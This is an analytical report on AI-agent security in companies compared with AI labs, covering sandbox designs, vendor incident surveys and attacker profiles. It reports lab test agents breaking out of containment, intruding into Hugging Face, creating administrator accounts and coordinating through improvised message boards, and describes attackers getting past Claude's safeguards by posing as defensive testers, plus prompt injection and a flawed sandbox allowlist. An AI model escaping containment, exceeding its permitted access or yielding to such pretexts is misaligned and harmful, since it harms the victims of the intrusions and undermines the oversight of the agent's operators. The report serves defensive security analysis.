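The claude.ai chat service runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and keeps the container's files only for that session. The agent's code can't touch the employee's computer, but the agent also can't work directly on files there or keep a workspace between sessions. Before launch, Anthropic spent most of its security effort on conventional problems, such as protecting its own systems and keeping customers' data apart.

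Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine. Anthropic at first relied on developers to approve risky steps, reasoning that they understand commands and already install unfamiliar packages several times a week. Users' attention to the approval requests faded within weeks, and Anthropic then added an optional sandbox.

**Claude Cowork.** Most users of this office agent can't read shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that would always apply without users having to judge commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access little of the computer beyond the folders the user selects. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a limited token for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own access.

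Cowork's design became slightly less strict after its first version. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. But Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and left only the code execution inside. The agent could then still respond and help the user fix the fault. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach.

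A company's employees can't misconfigure claude.ai's isolation. Claude Code's protection depends on settings that someone has to choose. Cowork's isolation is strong by default, but it hides the agent's activity from the company's security software. In all three products, the agent can also use any connectors the company or employee adds, so a strong sandbox doesn't help much if one of those connectors gives the agent access to the whole customer database.

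### How many companies have had an incident?

Most of the evidence about ordinary companies comes from surveys that security vendors paid for. The share of companies reporting some kind of problem ranges from about half to nearly nine in ten, and is even higher in one survey.

The lowest figure comes from Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026). Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports a survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a survey that the security company Token Security paid for. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey from Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*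 (2026) reports a survey by the security company Trellix. CIO Dive (2026) reports a figure from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents.

| Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Security | Over 380 security and technology professionals | An agent's action that the organisation did not intend, expect or authorise, confirmed or suspected | 49.8% |
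| Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | An agent's action outside its intended scope, including near-misses | 65% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An incident related to an AI agent | 65% |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | 75% |
| Gravitee | – | A security or privacy incident related to an agent, experienced or suspected | 88% |
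| Trellix | 600 heads of security | An insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% |

Much of the variation comes from the wording of the survey questions. If the online shop's support agent sent an unexpected but harmless email, a respondent should answer yes to Salt's question but might not call it an incident in the Token Security survey. Illumio counted warning signs and asked about AI in general. Gravitee and Salt both included suspicions, which a respondent could have without evidence.

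Trellix's question was especially broad, because any link between an incident and an autonomous system counted. The 95% therefore doesn't mean that the incidents were serious or that agents cause most of the harm. In the same survey, AI and other autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28% of insider incidents, compared with 43% for careless or accidental actions by people.

More than half of Cequence's 65% were near-misses. In 29% of the organisations, an agent's action had a measurable effect, such as data exposure or financial loss, and another 36% caught the problem before it had one. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* instead reports the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would be only 19% of all organisations. Cequence's version is almost certainly right, since 29 and 36 add up to 65. With only 202 respondents, sampling error alone could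 move the 29% by about six percentage points either way.

The two surveys that found 65% probably measured different things. In the Token Security survey, no respondent said there was no material business impact, which is hard to reconcile with the many near-misses in Cequence's results. Token Security's respondents may have counted only events that had already caused harm as incidents.

#### Why "at least one" is a poor measure

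All six surveys give the share of organisations with at least one event, and this share rises quickly with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of acting outside its scope in a given year, independently of the others. A company with one agent has a 5% chance of an event. For a company with 20 agents, the chance is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

That is close to the two 65% results, although each agent in this example stays within its scope in 19 years out of 20. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of Cequence's respondents ran more than 20 agents. Cequence Security says its sample consisted of organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, so small firms with one or two agents should expect lower rates.

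Salt's sample was different because it included organisations with no agents. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 86% of Salt's respondents' organisations used at least one agent. If Salt asked all respondents about unauthorised actions, the rate among organisations with agents was about 58%.

The surveys' figures could also be too low. A company can't report an action it never noticed, and most of Salt's respondents couldn't reliably trace what their agents had done.

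#### What the sponsors sell

Each sponsor sells products that address problems its survey found. Salt protects APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate, and its survey highlights unauthorised API calls. Token Security manages agents' identities, and its survey highlights unknown agents and access that remains after an agent is gone. This doesn't make the answers false, but a sponsor can influence the results through its choice of questions and headline figures. Outside research bodies worked on two of the surveys, though Token Security helped write the questionnaire for its own.

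The incident rates don't show that companies' setups are weaker than the labs'. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all have to answer yes to Salt's question, so the labs' rate would be 100%.

### Comparing the controls

Questions about specific controls are more useful for this comparison than incident rates, because a company either has a given control or doesn't. Respondents also have little reason to make their practices look worse than they are.

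The surveys repeatedly found that more companies were confident in their control over agents than had the controls to support it. In Cequence's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access. In Illumio's, 84% said they had visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of organisations were highly confident in their visibility, while 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year. These last two figures conflict less than they appear to, because a company with good visibility is more likely to find unknown agents.

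In Illumio's survey, only a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Other companies may also have such a definition but rely more on other controls.

Agents commonly seem to keep their access after their work is done. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a survey by Delinea, which sells access management software. In it, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended. In the Token Security survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

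The way agents log in also makes them hard to track. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 228 IT and security professionals. It found that 43% of organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. Respondents could choose more than one answer, since many companies do both.

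The table compares these results with what is known about the labs. It separates the labs' hacking tests from the agents their employees use at work.

| | Labs' hacking tests, up to July 2026 | Agents that lab employees use | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | OpenAI used a separate container for each run | OpenAI requires a sandbox for Codex; Anthropic uses a sandbox or a classifier for its most autonomous agents | Not known |
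| Outbound network | OpenAI blocked the direct route but left an indirect one; Irregular's tests were open by mistake | OpenAI uses an allowlist and requires approval for unfamiliar domains | Mostly not known; 14% let agents connect to any MCP server (Cequence Security) |
| Credentials | Many of OpenAI's runs shared one credential | Anthropic keeps production keys away from its main coding agent; OpenAI's practice is not known | 33% grant least privilege (Cequence Security); 43% use shared service accounts (Help Net Security) |
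| Monitoring | OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the tests; Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample afterwards | OpenAI monitors most of its coding agents | 49% can audit every action (Help Net Security); 12.5% can consistently trace all agents' full paths (Salt Security) |
| Stopping an agent | OpenAI took over five hours to start stopping its tests after the alert on 19 July | Not known | 17.5% can do it automatically (Salt Security); 32% can detect and contain a problem automatically within minutes (SecureWorld) |
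| Staff | Not known | Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work | Not known |

The largest gap in the evidence is in the first row. The SC Media commentary is mainly about agents breaking through barriers, but the surveys' main findings are about permissions, visibility and response times. They don't show how many companies run agents in containers or virtual machines. Prasakis's informal survey of people who use coding agents is too small to fill that gap.

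The strength of the labs' setups is uncertain too, because most of the evidence comes from the labs themselves. Alderson, who writes about software and security, points out that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. No outsider has published an assessment of whether OpenAI's barriers were better than those of a typical bank or retailer.

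The labs are probably ahead on monitoring in everyday work. Automated monitors at OpenAI read what most of its coding agents are thinking and doing, while about half of the respondents to Illumio's survey couldn't audit every action their agents took. The labs did much worse in tests. The earliest of the incidents Anthropic first disclosed went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office.

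The victims' own monitoring was just as uneven. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

Stopping an agent can be difficult even for a lab. OpenAI says its teams had reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Companies may have the same trouble, since 47% of Cequence's respondents could not reliably list all the agents they had deployed. Trellix's respondents estimated that an insider incident takes about seven hours to detect and eight more to respond to, but these estimates include incidents caused by people.

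The labs have also tightened their controls since July. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic has done so. The gap between labs and companies may therefore be wider now than the table shows, although many companies will have reacted to the same news.

### If the labs failed, will companies fail worse?

According to SC Media's commentary, the Hugging Face intrusion is a warning to every company, because if OpenAI couldn't contain its agents, companies with fewer resources are even less likely to contain theirs.

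#### Reasons to expect worse

Companies have fewer specialists than the labs. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents were using to exchange messages. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and began rebuilding a whole computing cluster. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic could spare 150 product engineers to concentrate on security. The online shop might have one IT administrator, who would also have to keep the website running.

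Security teams also often have little influence over deployment. Among Cequence's respondents, the head of security approved agents for production in only 16% of organisations. In Illumio's survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

Companies' agents also read more hostile content. In the labs' hacking tests, no outside attacker was trying to take over the agents, but the shop's support agent reads emails from strangers all day. An attacker who takes over a company's agent can do serious harm with it, even if the model would never misbehave on its own.

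#### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The labs created unusually dangerous conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI both deliberately ran their models without cyber safeguards and asked them to hack something. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible, and its agents could keep working on them for far longer than its products allow. None of these conditions apply when a company asks an agent to reconcile invoices.

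After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on the same hacking exercises. It compared the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models with the harness and system prompt its customers get. In preliminary experiments, the customer setup could reduce this behaviour by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI also ran Codex's auto-review on records of the incident. Auto-review has a second model check any action that needs extra permissions, then blocks risky actions or asks the user about them. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

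These results are a strong reason not to assume that a customer's agent will behave like the ones in July. But OpenAI says the rate "can drop" this far, so the average reduction may be smaller, and it hasn't published the starting rate. A harness and a prompt also make bad behaviour less likely without limiting what the agent can access. And if a company connects a model to its own harness with a two-line prompt, its setup may be closer to OpenAI's test conditions than to OpenAI's products, although OpenAI's classifiers for dangerous hacking requests would normally still apply.

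The chance that an agent breaks out in a given run is roughly the chance that it tries, times the chance that the barrier fails if it tries. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's agents try in half of all test runs and the barrier fails in 10% of those, so the agents break out in 5% of runs. If a company's agents try 100 times less often, they break out in only 0.5% of runs even if the company's barrier fails every time, a tenth of the lab's rate.

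So a company can have a much weaker sandbox than a lab and still have fewer break-outs per run. But the company may run its agents far more often than a lab runs one hacking test, and a successful prompt injection can make an agent try to break out when it otherwise wouldn't. The calculation also leaves out harm that requires no break-out, such as a fraudulent refund made through a tool the agent is allowed to use.

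Hosted agents weaken the argument further, because they run in the vendor's sandbox. A small firm that uses Codex in the cloud or claude.ai doesn't have to build its own, so its lack of security staff matters less. It still has to decide which data and accounts to connect to the agent.

Finally, the labs did not set a very high standard. Alderson criticises another OpenAI sandbox whose allowlist included Microsoft's entire cloud storage domain. The sandbox checked the name of the destination but not where the name led, which the agent could control. "Every infosec person I know would have failed that sandbox design in review," he writes. He also infers from Anthropic's decision to block outbound traffic by default that its earlier controls were loose. Many banks and government departments have blocked such traffic for years, so some companies may well have had better network controls than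 the labs.

#### Where the argument fits

The argument fits best when a company recreates the conditions of the labs' tests. The clearest example is a security team that uses agents to attack its own systems, because these agents have hacking tasks, powerful tools and often reduced safeguards. Pasquini and colleagues audited 12 such agents and found that an attacker could reach the host through ten of them, which suggests that their barriers are often weak too.

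It also fits a company that builds its own agent and gives it a command line, broad credentials and unrestricted outbound network access. The risk is greater if the company runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. No vendor then screens the requests, so the company has to supply every safeguard around the model. An employee who runs OpenClaw or Pi on a work laptop creates a smaller version of the same problem, often without the company's knowledge.

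The argument fits poorly when a vendor hosts the agent and the company connects it to only a few narrow tools. It hardly applies to the shop's support agent, which can look up customers and draft refunds but cannot run code, and so has no sandbox to escape from. That agent is more likely to cause harm because it has too much access to the customer table or because its refund tool pays out without approval. The finding that only a third of organisations grant least privilege is more relevant to those risks than what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

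## Who is most likely to attack a company through its agents?

Criminals who steal data for extortion are probably the most likely to attack a company through its agents, but state-backed groups could do the most harm. Attackers can often use an agent's access tokens and connectors (its links to other services) directly, without having to trick the model, and they now have their own AI agents to search for both.

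### Attacks on agents and attacks with agents

An attacker can exploit an agent that the company runs, for example by prompt injection or by stealing its token. An attacker can also use their own agents to break into a company, even one that runs no agents. News reports often call both "AI attacks", but the defences differ. The online shop can keep its support agent away from the full customer table, but it can't stop strangers from using their own agents to attack its website.

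In most AI-assisted attacks that officials described in late 2026, the attackers used their own agents. Many ran ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents looks for weak points, tries them and collects data. ARTEX has no model of its own, and when the FBI analysed copies that attackers controlled, it found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The developer released ARTEX in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then others had copied it, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI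 Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

These attacks endanger companies' agents because ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that get little security attention. The FBI's examples include supplier portals, old services and third-party integrations. An MCP server without a login and a token left in a code repository are similarly easy targets. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

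The number of attempts may matter even more than the speed. Suppose an attack works on 5% of companies, and a criminal group has time to try ten companies a month by hand. The group can expect one victim every two months. If agents let it try 200 a month, it can expect ten victims a month, including some firms, like the online shop, that nobody would have bothered to attack by hand.

Attackers can also use stolen access to run more attacks. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on its decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign, attackers stole keys to AI models and used them to run agents that searched for more keys. A company that exposes its support agent's model key could therefore end up paying for attacks on other companies.

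Obsidian Security's *The Frontier Models Were Doing Their Jobs* argues that AI removes the grace period companies used to have for fixing poor set-ups, such as connections that still work months after a trial has ended. Obsidian sells software that finds such access, but the point is sound because attackers can now search for it with almost no effort.

### Criminals who steal data for extortion

Extortion groups increasingly make money by stealing data instead of encrypting a victim's files. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, found that the share of extortion cases involving encryption fell from 92% to 78%, according to Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026*. It also found that attackers commonly used APIs and OAuth tokens to move from one system to another. Agents are attractive targets because their tokens may give access to the data that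 criminals want to steal. The Salesloft Drift breach showed how much customer data such tokens can expose.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes the best-documented case of criminals using agents for extortion. A human attacker got into a company's network through an API exposed to the internet, then directed several AI agents:

- One agent mapped the company's internal services.
- Others searched its code repositories and extracted tokens and passwords that developers had written into the code.
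- With those tokens, the attacker entered the system that stored the company's secrets and took its main administrator credentials.
- The attacker then used the company's software release system to steal cloud access keys.

The attacker, who was already using agents, used the keys to access the company's own AI services and continue the operation at the company's expense. Unit 42 points out that this also lets attackers hide their model requests among the company's ordinary ones.

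The intrusion took less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks, which makes the agents more than 30 times faster in elapsed time. Unit 42 found no new software flaw or unusual skill behind the attack. The attacker also tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but the company's ordinary rules for approving changes to those files blocked the attempt.

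Unit 42 doesn't name the victim, and the claim that the attacker used frontier models rests partly on what the attacker said during ransom negotiations. Unit 42 also found signs of AI use in its own investigation, such as structured notes that agents passed between sessions. In eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia calls the attack "a human-directed intrusion" in which AI organised the delegated work.

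Other criminals seem to need less skill. One attacker asked a model to find a way into a named healthcare organisation in Argentina, without explaining how. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike said the agent found and exploited a database flaw in 90 minutes (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In South Korea, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which they stole about 8.2 million records. The gang mostly used ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

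Some attackers now have more victims than they can handle. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* cites a Reuters report about a US company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands, only for them to tell it to wait until they had capacity. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that breaking in is no longer the slowest step for some groups, and that negotiation still requires people.

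### Groups that poison software packages

People who put malware into software packages usually want credentials, which they can use, sell or exploit to demand a ransom. They need enough skill to take over a maintainer's account or manipulate a project's release system. Developers and coding agents then install the infected packages. The best-documented case is the TanStack attack in May 2026, which reached devices at OpenAI and led to a ransom demand against Grafana Labs.

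These groups don't have to choose their victims in advance. The online shop could install a poisoned package from an attacker who had never heard of the shop.

AI tools may increase the number of attackers. According to the FBI, attackers can use ARTEX to map which organisations trust each other, break into a weak supplier and use that access to reach a larger company. In one case they used exposed cloud credentials to alter a system that distributes iPhone apps. Either an extortion group or a spy agency could use this route, so it is often unclear which kind of attacker is behind a poisoned release until somebody demands money or sells the data.

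### State-backed groups

State-backed groups mostly want secrets, though North Korean groups also steal money. They can afford skilled staff and long operations. They can attack a company directly, go through its suppliers, or get someone hired there under a false identity.

#### The Chinese operation of 2025

The best-documented case is an espionage operation that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* reports that the operation targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code to collect usernames and passwords from the targets' databases, then used them to steal private data. Anthropic says only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded.

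The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm doing defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks. Groups of Claude Code agents did 80–90% of the tactical work, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. People intervened fewer than seven times at critical decision points, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece by a GitLab executive.

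The agents were also unreliable. ICAEW's *November cyber roundup* notes that Claude made up usernames and passwords, and presented public information as stolen secrets. The attackers therefore had to check its results, so they saved less time. Models have become much better since 2025, so this limits attackers less now.

The attackers in this operation used their own agents and did not take over any of the victims' agents. The operation is still relevant to companies that deploy agents, because the attackers used stolen credentials to access private data, and many companies now keep such credentials where their agents run.

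Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company had good evidence of what the attackers asked Claude to do, but its own account is the main public evidence of who they were.

#### Chinese groups in 2026

In October 2026, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with China. Some reports say the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customer environments, but iAfrica describes that figure as the number they tried to enter. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, about 7% of that figure. Even a small company can become a state's target, because attackers may be able to reach thousands of customers through a single supplier.

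Two reports about another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, conflict, though both cite CrowdStrike. iAfrica reports that the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The reports may cover different periods or define a breach differently, so nine is the safer minimum until somebody explains the gap.

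#### North Korean operators

North Korean groups steal money more than most other state-backed attackers do. One group, BlueNoroff, approaches finance executives and cryptocurrency developers with fake job interviews and sometimes spends a long time building trust before sending malware, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Malware on a developer's machine could also reach the coding agent there and its credentials.

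The same article reports that the security company Trellix attributed 18% of the state activity it detected between April and September 2025 to North Korean groups, the largest share of any country. That figure covers what Trellix's customers encountered, so it may not represent companies in general. A headline in NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* says the FBI has blamed North Korea for a record $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though it doesn't mention agents.

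According to the GitLab executive, North Korean and Chinese attackers use AI at every stage of their operations, including to create identities, which would help with fake job applications. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents from 2025, also describes state-backed groups relying more on fake employment. A fake employee might get a company laptop, a coding agent and access to the internal assistant on the first day.

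### Opportunists who plant instructions

Opportunists can put a prompt injection on a web page, in a product review or in a public document and wait for agents to read it. They usually want easy money, and they need little skill beyond writing text that some model will follow. Newer models make this harder, but an attacker can leave the text in place for months and reach many companies' agents.

The evidence of harm is thin. The best-documented injection attacks, such as EchoLeak, are still researchers' demonstrations, although real thefts may have gone unnoticed.

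For the online shop, the most likely opportunist is probably a customer trying to get a refund. That customer would already be writing to the support agent, know what an order looks like, and lose little if the attempt failed.

### Insiders

Insiders already have accounts and know where the valuable data is. They may want money or revenge, or may just be curious about a colleague's salary. They need almost no technical skill to exploit an assistant that has wider access than they do. They can also connect a personal agent to a work account before they leave the company and keep using it afterwards if nobody cancels the access token.

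Most of the data concerns carelessness. A security vendor quoted in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* says that almost half of employees use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, and that a third have shared company research or datasets with them. Few of these people are attacking their employer.

Companies have little reason to publicise an employee's deliberate misuse of an agent, so it could happen much more often than public records show.

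### Outside researchers and Cathedral

Security researchers attack companies' agents to earn rewards, win customers or build a reputation. Many are highly skilled, and they have found most of the publicly known ways to take over an agent. They generally report a flaw before they publish it, so their attacks usually do more good than harm. But a company has to treat an unexplained intrusion as hostile until it knows who is responsible.

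In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral reported that it had gained access to Anthropic's business systems. Its staff had tried for several days and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which got in through flaws in third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and information about salaries and job offers.

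Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security risk and broke the rules of Anthropic's reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral sells cyber security services to the US government, so it benefits if the breach looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor.

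Cathedral used agents to attack ordinary business software and is not known to have taken over any of Anthropic's own agents. It got in through Anthropic's suppliers' software, even though Anthropic had spent months strengthening its security. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. He said that connections between third-party apps and company systems remain a problem for the whole industry. Companies create more of these connections whenever they give an agent a new tool.

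### Official warnings in late 2026

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. In some cases, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise attack several organisations at once.

The NCSC followed on 24 November, saying it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September across several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to full compromise of systems. It named ARTEX and five similar tools, and said that they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Attackers paired them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

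The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attackers mostly exploited leaked or default passwords, weak APIs and configuration mistakes. The tools send so many requests that defenders can easily notice them, although future tools may be harder to notice.

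Palo Alto Networks' 2025 cases support the NCSC's view, since preventable gaps contributed materially to more than 90% of the breaches. But identifying the missing control after an attack is much easier than applying every control everywhere beforehand. Cathedral's route is also a partial exception, because a company can't patch a supplier's unknown flaw, though it can limit what the supplier's software can access. The NCSC was describing attacks it saw against companies' systems in general, so its statement doesn't show that the same practices would prevent prompt injection.

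On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning that attackers had used AI for several stages of their intrusions, with limited human involvement, against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the FBI told organisations to pay particular attention to exposed online services, employee and supplier portals, and cloud systems.

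The warning came after breaches of an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the US Agriculture Department. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX to carry out the breaches, according to a New York Times report cited by Hindustan Times. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

### Ranking the actors

The table ranks the actors by how often they appear in public reports of attacks that exploit agents, or the credentials, packages and connections agents depend on. It also ranks them by how much harm they could do to a typical company, assuming the company's agents are the same in each case. Rank 1 is the highest.

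| Actor | Observed frequency | Potential harm | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals who steal data for extortion | 1 | 2 | Good for attacks in general, moderate for attacks through agents |
| Groups that poison packages | 2 | 3 | Good |
| State-backed groups | 3 | 1 | Good for attacks in general, weak on who was responsible |
| Outside researchers | 4 | 6 | Good, because they publish their work |
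| Insiders | 5 | 4 | Weak |
| Opportunists who plant instructions | 6 | 5 | Weak |

Criminals are the most frequent attackers, and they target many companies. In April 2026, Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said that criminal threats such as ransomware were still the most common risk to organisations (Daily Maverick, 2026). Criminals also have the broadest choice of targets, since almost any company has data it would pay to keep private.

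Groups that poison software packages rank above state-backed groups here because their malware has repeatedly reached the developers' machines where coding agents run, while public accounts of state operations mostly describe attacks on other systems. The order could easily be reversed, since one poisoned package can reach hundreds of companies, but state-backed groups have also used agents against hundreds.

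State-backed groups can do the most harm because they can combine skill, money and patience. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the NCSC traced most of the UK's nationally significant incidents to foreign governments. About 75% of the more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026 were traced to foreign governments, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. These figures cover serious cases that reached a government agency, so they are weak evidence about the attacks a small retailer usually faces.

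The damage to one company can be severe. A group later reported to be Chinese kept long-term access to the development systems of F5, a network technology company. Some customers then hesitated to renew their contracts. F5 forecast revenue growth of 0% to 4% for its 2026 financial year, while Wall Street had expected about 9%.

Extortion groups rank just below states because they want to cause enough harm to make a company pay. Groups that compromise software packages come next, since they can steal credentials from many companies but may not have time to exploit each one. Insiders can do great damage with their legitimate access, though usually only to their own employer. Opportunists and researchers rank lower because opportunists seldom know what an agent can reach and most researchers try to avoid causing harm.

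The lower half of the frequency ranking is based mainly on judgement. Researchers publish their successful attacks, while insiders and opportunists hide theirs, so the public record probably exaggerates the difference in frequency between them. The whole ranking also overstates attacks that security firms can detect, relative to less noticeable misuse of an agent's permissions.

#### How certain is the attribution?

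It is hardest to tell who is behind an attack when criminals and states use the same tools. Amazon had only moderate confidence that the ARTEX activity it recorded came from several groups linked to China. Some of that activity, such as stealing AI keys and using deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, could just as easily be ordinary crime. In another case, an attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code against South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Reports describe the attacker as Chinese-speaking, but that does not establish who the attacker worked for.

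AI may make it harder to identify attackers. Analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new malware for each operation, so investigators can't rely as much on recognising a group's usual tools. But a company rarely needs to know who is likely to attack it to choose its defences. If a token can export every customer record, the company should limit the token's permissions whether a criminal or a spy is more likely to steal it.

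The ranking also depends on the company. The online shop should worry most about extortion groups, poisoned packages and customers who try to manipulate its refund agent. A firm that manages IT for thousands of clients should give much more weight to state-backed groups, which could use the firm to reach its clients.

### Will attackers use coordinated agents?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI predicted that attackers will deliberately use groups of cooperating agents against organisations. It called this a credible near-term threat to businesses and said it expects the attacks to be more sophisticated than the one by its own agents.

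The prediction draws on what OpenAI saw in July. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on an improvised message board, where agents in other test runs could use them. Agents also shared tools and exploits, and made rules for resolving conflicts between their actions. OpenAI concludes that companies should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, or that human attention limits how many routes an attacker can try at once.

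Part of the forecast had already come true. The Chinese operation in 2025 used groups of Claude Code agents, and the attacker in Unit 42's case gave different jobs to different agents, which shared their results. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of attacker groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents. Anyone who can install ARTEX can run several agents together.

The rest is less certain. People still set the goals and made the main decisions in the Chinese operation and in Unit 42's case. OpenAI's agents found and exploited unknown flaws, while the NCSC saw attackers use only known ones. An unreleased research model did most of the work in July, but many ARTEX users run much cheaper models. OpenAI's agents also had unusual advantages, including a shared place to communicate and a lot of computing time that nobody had to steal or buy.

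These differences may not last long. Attackers have already lied about their purpose to get leading models to help them, and cheaper models keep improving. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for all organisations. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states.

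OpenAI is probably right about where attacks are heading, but the evidence so far shows only that attackers coordinate agents to exploit ordinary mistakes faster and against more companies. The full forecast would have stronger support if agents in an attack found new flaws and shared them across several victims without a person directing each step. A company that waits for such an attack before cleaning up old tokens and connectors leaves them open to attacks that criminals can already carry out.

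## Which controls limit the damage most?

Controls that narrow what an agent can reach in a single run usually limit damage the most. They still work after an attack has succeeded, while better models and filters only make an attack less likely to succeed.

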